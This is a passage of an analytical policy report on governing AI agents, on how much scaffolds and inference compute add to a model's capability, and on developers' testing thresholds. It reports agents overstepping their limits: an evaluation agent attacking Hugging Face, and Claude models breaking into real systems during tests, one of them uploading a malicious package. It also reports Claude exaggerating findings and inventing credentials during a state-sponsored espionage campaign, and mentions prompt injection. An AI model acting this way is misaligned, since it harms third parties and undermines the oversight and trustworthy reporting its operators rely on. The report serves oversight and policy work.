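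The plan also assumes that somebody builds the market before agents spread through the ordinary economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper on the same idea, distinguishes markets that people design from those that grow on their own, and closed markets from open ones. The paper treats a fully open market that grows on its own as the default, which amounts to agents taking part in the existing economy. The designed market is therefore more realistic for a sector that can control entry, such as a trading exchange, than for agents in general.

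### Tracing an agent to its operator

Agent identifiers could work without a special market. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes a label that shows whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction. A stronger version also links the agent's action to a particular agent, user, developer and deployer. A bank could ask for the label before letting an agent move money. After an incident, investigators could use it to find the right logs, and governments could use it to count how often agents work in high-risk settings. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says shared systems outside the agents should provide attribution, shape how agents interact, and detect and undo harm.

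An autonomous agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to download. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct what the agent had done. Separately, OpenAI noticed strange activity in one of its own evaluations, which had produced the attack. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), nobody knew whose agent it was until the two investigations connected, because the traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. The victim of an attack sees the harmful actions but not the account behind them, and the developer, which has the account records, may not know about the harm.

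An identifier would have helped here because OpenAI had good reason to stop its own agent. A criminal would remove the label or steal someone else's. Services could refuse agents without one, but an agent that breaks into a service bypasses that check, and one that pretends to be a person may get through. Identifiers are much better at dealing with accidents and careless operators than with deliberate attackers. Identifiers open to everyone would also expose what people use their agents for, so the fuller details would have to be available only to investigators.

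| Proposal | Who would act | What they would see | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari's measures | The company serving the model | Accounts, amounts of use, requests, answers and tool calls | An answer, heavy use or a customer's access |
| Cloud governance on rented machines | The cloud company | The customer's identity and pattern of use, but not the content | The rental |
| Joint tests of agents | Developers, perhaps with government institutes | How agents behave together before release | A release |
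| Tomašev and colleagues' market | Its operators and certified overseers | Recorded transactions and each agent's owner | One agent, a group or the whole market |
| Agent identifiers | Agent providers and the services that agents use | Which agent acted, and for whom | An agent's access to a service |

### Models on private machines

All these proposals can fail if someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own hardware. No provider receives the requests, no cloud company rents out the machines, and the operator can leave out any identifier. Ansari accepts that the measures then have nothing to monitor and would instead put controls on the chips themselves. Some networks also split a single request among machines owned by strangers in several countries, so nobody sees the whole job.

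The usual reply is that extra inference compute helps most in large amounts, and few people own many chips. This is true of very large operations but less reassuring for smaller ones. If a private machine took a minute per run, the team of twenty's four thousand runs would take less than three days, and a patient attacker would not need the cloud.

Strong attackers still have a reason to use models hosted by others while those are more capable than the ones they can download. The group that built its scaffold around Claude Code had a state sponsor and still used a commercial product, which left records with the company that ran it. Monitoring gives providers a chance to catch such attackers, and it makes attacks harder for others by pushing them towards weaker models. These benefits shrink as open-weight models catch up.

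## How much capability comes from outside the model

How soon a downloaded model becomes good enough for an attacker depends partly on how much capability the attacker can add without retraining it. Goemans and colleagues think scaffolds and inference compute bring large, cheap gains, and that a weak model with enough of this help can match a much stronger one. Heim and Koessler allowed for such gains in 2024 but didn't expect them to lift a model past several generations of better-trained ones.

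Which models gain matters as well as how much they gain. Suppose a good scaffold adds 20 points to every model's score. Testers then have to look beyond the bare model, but the strongest abilities still come from the same few companies. If the scaffold adds 30 points to a weak model and 5 to a strong one, those companies' lead shrinks, and watching them becomes less useful. If the strong model gains more, those companies matter even more, though their models become harder to test.

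Early estimates measured enhancements in training compute. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues calculated how much extra training would have brought the same improvement as a given enhancement. According to a summary by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, some techniques were worth 10 to 100 times the pretraining compute, and one agent scaffold about 10 times. Goemans and colleagues cite the same work for a figure of 1,000 times for specialised datasets. These figures describe models that got little from long runs. They also assume a stable relationship between compute and ability, which has been harder to believe since Kaplan's disclosure. Recent studies mostly compare scores and costs directly.

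### Repeated attempts

By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, a model that completes a task 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries. Repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds and someone can recognise a success.

Between those cases, extra attempts can make up for lower ability. A model that succeeds 5% of the time needs 45 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. At a 1% success rate it needs 230, and at 0.1% about 2,300. A cheap model can therefore keep up with a stronger one on tasks it can occasionally do, until its attempts cost more than using the stronger model.

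The 92% figure also assumes a 5% chance on every task. More often, 5% is an average over many tasks, some of which the model can never do, and the same average then gives very different results.

| How a 5% average arises | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 5% chance | 5% | 92% |
| Half the tasks have a 10% chance, the rest none | 5% | 50% |
| One task in ten has a 50% chance, the rest none | 5% | 10% |

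Checking can fail too. Suppose a model answers correctly 5% of the time, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. Over 50 attempts, the checker will almost certainly accept something, but the first answer it accepts has only about a 51% chance of being right, and more attempts don't improve that figure. This kind of error is much less likely with a proof that a computer can verify than with a medical diagnosis.

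### What extra inference compute buys

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested this at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that doesn't sell models. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, the same simple scaffold and five benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). Each model did ten long runs of every task. In half of the runs, the scaffold marked each submitted answer right or wrong, and in the other half it only confirmed receipt. They set budgets in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

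| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain from the larger budget (points) | Gain from repeated submissions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
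| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| HealthBench (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together. The software figures in the fourth column are small mainly because evaluators already allow generous budgets for software tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from a lower budget and finds that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raises performance on these tasks by about 25%. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and gains on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models.

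Repeated submissions raised scores on every benchmark, but most of the gain came early. The first three submissions brought 90% of the gain on FrontierMath and HealthBench, while reaching 90% on Humanity's Last Exam took 12 or 13. This pattern looks more like the bottom row of the earlier table than the top one. The models solved some tasks within a few tries and kept failing at the others.

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points when models were told which answers were wrong and 9 points when they were not. The scores also count a task as solved if any submission was right, which overstates the ability of a model that cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models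 reached a correct answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

Gains continued for longer on security tasks, which are easier to check. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the testing firm Irregular, reports that models released from November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. A run at the 50 million limit cost about $10 on average. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size required twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

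AISI has also expressed the gain as a time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. AISI reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon of frontier models on security tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. Horizons measured at the smaller budget had been doubling every 4.7 months, and at that rate the larger budget was worth about thirteen months of progress in the models. This is the strongest support in the data for Goemans and colleagues' view that the gains are large and cheap.

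The evidence gives weaker support to the view that smaller models share in the gains. In AISI's example, the same increase in tokens raised another recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. That sixfold gain was smaller than the sevenfold gain at the frontier, and the gap between them grew from 80 minutes to 10 hours. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested stopped improving at smaller budgets than the newer ones did.

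AISI's tests on simulated computer networks also suggest that much of the capability comes from the base model. AISI compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step practice attack. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59% across this and a second network. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6. Even with a 59% improvement, GPT-4o would have completed fewer than three steps.

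### Small models with more compute

Goemans and colleagues base their claim about small models on two examples. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) tests a method on an open-weight Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The model writes 16 answers to a question. It then reads them in groups of four, writes new answers that combine them, and repeats this for ten rounds, producing at least 160 answers per question. According to Goemans and colleagues, the small model then performed about as well as o3-mini on its high setting.

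The paper reports that one score rose from 37.78% to 59.31% at the same settings. The method also did better than having the model refine a single answer ten times, but it did worse than a simple majority vote on one multiple-choice test, where votes are easy to count.

The second example is DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It beat Gemini 3, which Goemans and colleagues consider the better model overall, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. That is a small increase for closing a gap, but the figures come from DeepSeek itself, and they show only that the two models were already close on those benchmarks.

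Neither example separates the effect of inference compute from that of better training, because small models have been improving without extra inference compute. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard and found that the model size needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned some of these models to the benchmarks. Even so, much of a small model's parity with last year's large one may come from its weights, which would be a problem for compute thresholds but not for tests of the model itself.

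### Scaffolds

Studies of scaffolds seem to contradict one another. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, regularly runs SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model must fix 500 real bugs in Python programs. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold shifts the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, with a larger effect for weaker models. A separate Epoch AI review concludes that the scaffold affects the score on this benchmark as much as the model's raw ability does.

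Gundlach and colleagues reach a similar view from a public leaderboard that ran 18 models under several scaffolds. In the most extreme cases, switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. The price of a given level of performance usually falls about tenfold a year, so they equate this saving with roughly two years of progress. Scaffolds explained more of the variation in their data than models did. They warn that the results depend on the general scaffold they used for comparison, and that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to the tests.

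Goemans and colleagues also cite Poetiq, a company that builds scaffolds on other firms' models, as evidence that a developer may not find the best scaffold for its own model before release. They give no figure, and Poetiq has a commercial interest in this claim.

Other researchers have found almost no gain from changing the software around the model. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the two commercial coding agents with its own general-purpose scaffolds, which METR had not tuned to any company's models. Claude Code did better than the plain scaffold in 50.7% of statistical resamples, about what chance would give, and Codex did better in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result. METR suggests this may be because the products are built mainly for people who check in on the work, whereas its tests run without a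 person.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds, then reran the same combinations unchanged, a control that most of these studies lack. The control is important because repeated runs of one setup on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 6 points by chance. On the benchmark's 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of about 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. The table shows how many of those 45 tasks three of the models passed, averaged over repeated runs where available.

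| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10.5 | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.5 | 20.5 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.3 | 37 | 38 |

In individual runs, the weakest model passed 10 to 15 tasks whatever scaffold it used, and the strongest passed 36 to 38. The scaffold did matter with some models. OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but trailed both rivals by 8 to 9 points with another Qwen model on a larger set of tasks, apparently because it did not continue answers that had hit a length limit. Liu and Han also cite Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark on which scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the model fixed and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the scaffold fixed.

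Much of the contradiction disappears once scaffolds are separated by what they were compared with. In one study that Liu and Han describe, the same scaffold scored 19.1% when researchers connected it to the benchmark in a minimal way and 73.4% when they connected it fully. Replacing a poor scaffold with a competent one can therefore add 50 points, but replacing a competent one with an elaborate one usually adds a few, if any. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) uses a competent baseline, the minimal mini-SWE-agent, and compares it with three fuller scaffolds for four models on 58 chains of coding requests. None of the twelve combinations beat the baseline on the first attempt, and the worst scored 29.3 points lower.

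In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly. Because all three changed together, the results don't show how much of the rise came from the scaffold.

Scaffolds have a larger and more consistent effect on cost than on success rates. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds and found that success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, but the tokens used per solved task differed by up to fortyfold. Cost limits the number of attempts. If a scaffold makes each attempt forty times cheaper, the money that bought one attempt buys forty, and the model with a 5% chance reaches about 87%, provided the attempts are independent and someone can check them. A scaffold that doesn't raise the success rate of a single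 attempt could therefore still make an attack affordable.

### Other tasks, and smaller models

Most of this evidence comes from repairing software, where a strong model with a terminal can open files, run tests and see the errors. The results are different for general office and research tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three scaffolds with five models on GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The choice of scaffold changed one model's accuracy by up to 28 points. The results contradicted Starace's prediction, published beforehand, that the most capable models would be the least sensitive to scaffolds. On the harder tasks, the strongest Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, gained the most.

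The 28-point figure leaves out runs that failed because of a software fault. With those runs included, Opus's gap was 14 points. Some of the difference may also come from the web tools, since the simplest scaffold had a different set from the other two. Switching off the models' own extended reasoning, as Starace did, probably helped the scaffolds that make a model plan before it acts.

Small models may need help that large ones no longer need. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) removes parts of a scaffold one at a time from two models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Removing the scaffold's tools or its file of lessons from earlier work hurt the smaller model most. The lessons file helped the larger model only when combined with a running ledger, and together they raised its score by 0.092 on tasks that the scaffold's designers had held back. Rules that forced certain behavior made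 little difference, except for a final check that helped the smaller model finish its work. These gains are useful but far smaller than the gap between models of this size and frontier models.

### Old scaffolds on new models

If better models take over what scaffolds used to do, systems gain would last only until the next model. The coding results support this. In Liu and Han's study, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 93.1% of the larger set of tasks with mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single tool for running commands. It passed 95.1% with Claude Code and 93.4% with OpenCode. They also describe a study that tested 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold with the same model. Scores did not improve significantly, and token use nearly doubled.

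Those results show that elaborate coding scaffolds now add little to strong models. They don't show that any particular scaffold was once useful and later became useless, because that would require testing the same scaffold on successive models. *DarwinX* (2026), which presents a method for automatically improving scaffolds while the model stays fixed, says its developers have not measured this. They expect that when a new model learns a behaviour during training, the part of the scaffold that supplied it becomes unnecessary.

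Developers may also be tying models more closely to their own scaffolds. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's records scored as much as 29 points lower when researchers moved them to another. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code and improve the two together, which outside firms could not easily copy. They cannot confirm this from their data, though Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark. If they are right, the largest system gains would go to the companies that model-level and entity-based rules already cover.

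### Several copies or several models

A fair test of a multi-agent system compares it with one agent that has the same total budget. McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison by calculating the effect of dividing a fixed number of tokens among several short runs instead of using them in one long run. Dividing them worked best on question-and-answer benchmarks such as HealthBench. It worked worst on tasks where the model builds something step by step on a computer, because each short run has to start over. The team of twenty agents in the running example does some of both kinds of work. It can search twenty parts of a program at once, but a repair that affects the whole program is hard to split.

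One of the three scaffolds Starace tested used three copies of the same model, one to plan, one to act and one to rate the work. On harder tasks, it beat the simple loop for the Anthropic models but not for Google's or OpenAI's. METR's simpler comparison also suggests that the better scaffold depends on the model. In preliminary results, GPT-5 did better with a scaffold that has one adviser and several actors and raters, while Claude Opus 4.5 did better with a simple loop. Neither study mixed models from different companies or held total cost equal, so they don't show whether a mixture beats the best single model for the same money.

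A single impressive result from a third-party system would not show how much the system contributed either. Suppose a start-up's research system, running another company's model, proved a famous conjecture after three days. Someone would have to give the same model a plain scaffold and the same three days to find out how much the start-up's system added.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented jump in capability from a new model came in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen public security benchmarks into one index and puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

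Most of those benchmarks measure whether a model can exploit a flaw that someone has already described. Epoch's verdict on this skill is clear, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a step up over earlier frontier models, especially in attacks with many steps. On AISI's second simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model failed all 10. A model with a 5% chance of success would also fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time, so the other models' true success rates may be above zero, but they are very unlikely to be near 30%.

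Epoch is much less sure that the model was a big advance in finding unknown flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations searched much harder than before. The start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this does not match what Mythos Preview did. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and gave four false alarms.

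The two skills differ as the repeated-attempts calculation would suggest. Many cheap searches can run at the same time and only one has to succeed, so spending more can substitute for a better model. An attack with many steps fails if any step fails, and Mythos Preview had a real advantage there. It also wasted less of its users' time on false alarms, because a model that can exploit a flaw can confirm that it is real.

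A newer model also helps the people who supervise it. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave each eight hours of working time to speed up the same program. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

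### How the gain varies

How easily answers can be checked explains more of these results than any other property of the task. In software, security and much of mathematics, checks are quick and reliable, so an agent can correct itself and extra compute keeps helping. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests to AI research tasks, and models did much worse on those that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful. More attempts would not obviously help, because someone would have to read them all to find a good one.

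In most of the tests, the base model sets the limit, and a better one often gains more from extra compute. A weak model gains most where it already succeeds occasionally or started with a poor scaffold. These results are closer to Heim and Koessler's expectation than to the claim that small models can catch up with the frontier. But AISI found that a run costing about $10 gave thirteen months' worth of progress. That is too much for a regulator to ignore, and anyone with access to the model can pay for such a run.

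The most serious gap in this evidence is biological weapons. The dangerous abilities measured here all concern computer security, where an attempt takes minutes or hours and the result is clear. In biology, someone has to test an answer in a laboratory, which takes days or weeks and uses materials and skilled labour. Fifty attempts would be expensive even if running the model were free, so the security results probably overstate how much extra inference compute would help in biology. Scaffolds might still help by giving a model better literature searches or laboratory software, but none of these studies measured that.

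## Whether testing a model shows what systems built on it will do

Outsiders can add to a model's abilities without retraining it, so a developer who tests a model before release has to predict what they will later get it to do. The largest companies base their procedures for this on capability thresholds.

### How developers test

The procedures start by describing who might use AI to do serious harm, and how. A model reaches the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons if it gives someone with basic technical training real help in making a known weapon, compared with what that person could do with the tools of 2021. Nobody can test this directly, so testers use substitute tasks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), they check how much useful information the system gives about each stage of making a biological weapon, and whether it can use outside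 tools, for example to order materials online.

Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, is meant to match what a determined attacker could do, rather than an average customer. OpenAI's testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. If the company plans to publish the weights, they should also fine-tune the model, since attackers could do the same. OpenAI runs automated tests first and chooses a warning score for each in advance. If the results are unclear, it can order slower studies with outside experts or laboratory work. A group of senior staff then recommends whether to treat the threshold as crossed.

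OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolds and techniques keep improving. A result below the threshold means only that these testers did not reach it with these methods. Developers deal with this uncertainty by leaving a safety margin and testing again.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below the dangerous level, so that a warning comes before a model could reach that level between two full assessments. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the dangerous score is 60, the alert is at 45, and testers get a score of 44 from a new model, which triggers no alert. If an outside firm's scaffold later adds 10 points and a larger token budget adds 8, that firm's system scores 62, and there is no new model to prompt another assessment. The margin between the alert and the dangerous level therefore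 has to cover the largest gain that anyone will find before the next test. Google DeepMind may test more often or move the alert if progress makes its margin too thin.

Choosing the margin has proved difficult. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the first version of its policy, which called for tests that left a sixfold buffer for further scaling (Anthropic 2026). In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish that buffer, and it conceded that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. This was a serious omission because repeated attempts are among the easiest ways for an outsider to get better results from a model, though Anthropic thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low.

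The same review lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush. Better tests are a good reason for the change, but it also gives outsiders three more months to improve on the testers' scaffold.

### What the companies assess

All three companies test models inside scaffolds. They differ more over whether a new system, as opposed to a new model, calls for a test.

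OpenAI has the most explicit rule. Its framework covers any agentic system that substantially extends what AI can do, including significant agents that only its own staff use. A model whose weights haven't changed can also need a second assessment if OpenAI significantly changes how it deploys the model, such as by adding major features or allowing fine-tuning, and the change makes the earlier assessment out of date.

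The framework covers a deployment only if it has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards do not address, and OpenAI's own safety group decides doubtful cases. The framework also applies only to OpenAI's deployments, so if the start-up in the running example built its coding agent on an OpenAI model, the clause would not require anyone to assess the agent, however much the start-up added to the model.

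Some of OpenAI's thresholds already describe a model with tools. Its higher cybersecurity threshold, Critical, includes a "tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for a forthcoming model, Astra. By September it had gathered more evidence, and it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold "with the right tools and access". OpenAI applied the label to the model, although the ability belongs to the model and its tools together.

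The published framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was preparing another version. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to the models that the AI Act covers and summarises how the company meets European requirements.

Under Google DeepMind's version 3.1, from April 2026, testing comes closest to predicting what other people's systems will do. The company's testers try to use suitable scaffolds and inference compute so that they also assess the systems people are likely to build with the model. The company normally does a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. It does another for a later version if that version is materially more capable and the company believes the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. A new scaffold from an outside firm does not automatically lead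 to an assessment, but the company monitors its models after release and can respond to what it finds.

Google DeepMind also concedes in the framework that outsiders may put far more effort into bringing out a model's abilities than it puts into assessing them. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try harder than it does, so it can use its own rate of progress as evidence. It expects any acceleration there to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". A thief who stole only the weights would therefore gain less, which Google DeepMind counts as a reason against the most expensive security measures.

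Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) states its thresholds in terms of "AI systems" but requires the company to report on "in-scope models", meaning all its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research. Anthropic reports every three to six months, with a separate analysis in between if it releases a significantly more capable model.

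One of its thresholds depends on where people use the AI. It covers systems that an organisation relies on heavily and that have enough access and independence to commit sabotage with catastrophic effects later on. The same model could be above this threshold inside an AI company and below it in a language-learning app. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) therefore assesses internal and external use separately, and argues that misaligned behaviour is less likely to cause a catastrophe through external use.

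A threshold can also apply to the whole company. Anthropic counts AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if the rate of progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include automation. At double the rate, one year brings as much progress as two years did before, so if effective compute had been multiplying by 9 each year, it would now multiply by 81.

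*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents from November. In a filing for its stock market listing, the company announced that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had concluded in the system card for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Both can be true, because the filing concerns the company's research as a whole. A regulator who read only the system card would have missed the judgment in the filing, which is the more important one.

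| Company | What the thresholds describe | What it assesses | What starts a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | A model, sometimes with tools | Frontier models and highly capable agents that OpenAI deploys | A new model or agent, or a significant change to an existing deployment |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Models or systems | A model, with scaffolds and compute that others are likely to use | First external release, or a materially more capable version |
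| Anthropic, version 3.4 | AI systems, and the company's own pace of research | Public models and the riskiest internal ones | A date every three to six months, or a significantly more capable model |

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's assessment of ChatGPT agent, a product it released in July 2025, is a good example of a developer testing an assembled system. The product combined OpenAI's earlier research tool, which read and summarised many web pages, with its earlier agent that operated a web browser. OpenAI added a terminal and connections to services such as the user's email, and used reinforcement learning to train a new model to use these tools together.

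This was the first release that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology and chemistry, the lower of its two thresholds. Its system card described this as a precaution. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards that the threshold requires.

ChatGPT agent's tools created new things to test. A model in a chat window can explain a scientific paper, but the user has to find the paper, run the calculations and deal with any suppliers. ChatGPT agent could search, calculate and fill in forms in one session. One of the framework's examples, ordering materials online, can't be meaningfully tested on a model without a browser. The tools also created a risk unrelated to biology, because someone could hide instructions in a web page and trick the agent into leaking private information from the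 user's accounts. Partly for this reason, OpenAI left ChatGPT's memory feature out of the agent at launch.

Because the weights and the tools changed together, the High label does not show how much each contributed. Testing the new model without the tools and the older model with all of them would help separate their effects. If the older model had done nearly as well with the tools, an outside firm could have built a similar system months earlier without having to assess it. OpenAI could examine this system before release only because it had built the system itself.

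### The espionage campaign

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a campaign in which outsiders assembled the system. Anthropic detected the activity in September and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

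Anthropic had trained the model and written Claude Code. The group added software that divided an operation among several copies of Claude, collected their results, and connected the copies mostly to ordinary security tools that anyone can obtain. The coordination was new, and neither Anthropic nor the makers of the tools had built it.

Anthropic's pre-release tests of its 2025 models covered hacking, using puzzles of the kind found in security competitions and simulated networks to attack. Such tests are a reasonable guide to whether one copy of a model can carry out a step of an attack, but a poorer guide to a long operation in which many copies work at once and experienced people choose the targets and correct mistakes. The human skill is an example of what Goemans and colleagues call asset gain, since a developer's testers do not usually have a state's intelligence officers to work with.

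Better tests would not have been enough, because Anthropic's policy had no capability threshold for cyberattacks. Even if Anthropic had accurately forecast the campaign, the policy would not have required it to act, though it could have done so anyway. Version 3.4 still has no such threshold. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a threshold for cyberattacks.

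A test can also overstate what outsiders will achieve. Anthropic reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings during the campaign and sometimes invented login details, so the operators had to check its work. The company considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Its account is the only detailed one, and several outside security researchers doubted that AI had done as much of the work as Anthropic estimated.

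### Security tests that reached real systems

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfigured test environment had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

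The testers had built the whole system themselves, from a model, hacking tasks, tools and a statement that nothing was real. Only the network did not match that description. The model's weights would have been the same if the connection had been closed. Because a score for hacking ability measures whether a model can break in and not whether it should, that would have been much the same too.

The model still mattered, because a more cautious one might have stopped. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. A defender of model-level rules could therefore fairly ask for tests of caution as well as skill.

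It is hard to test whether a model will stop when it sees signs that its targets are real. Testers could plant such signs in a sealed environment, but the signs would be false. A model that correctly worked out that it was in a test would carry on, and so would a reckless model that ignored the signs. The testers would have to tell the two apart by reading the model's reasoning, which is not always a reliable record of why it acted.

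OpenAI had a similar problem when an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal security testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI tightened its sealed test environments, network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the changes to the attack on Hugging Face described earlier and the early evidence about Astra.

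These incidents weaken one of the arguments that OpenAI's framework allows for releasing a dangerous model. A developer may argue that a misaligned model cannot cause harm because the system is designed not to give it the necessary access. That argument can be sound, but it is about the system, and a single wrong setting can make it false without changing any of the model's test results.

### Groups of agents

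In each of the first two cases, the system could do more than its model. Two studies from November 2026 found instead that agents behaved worse because of how people had grouped them.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on software and consulting tasks. The teams could act less safely, and much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Appointing one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team, but letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise each other's work did not reliably help.

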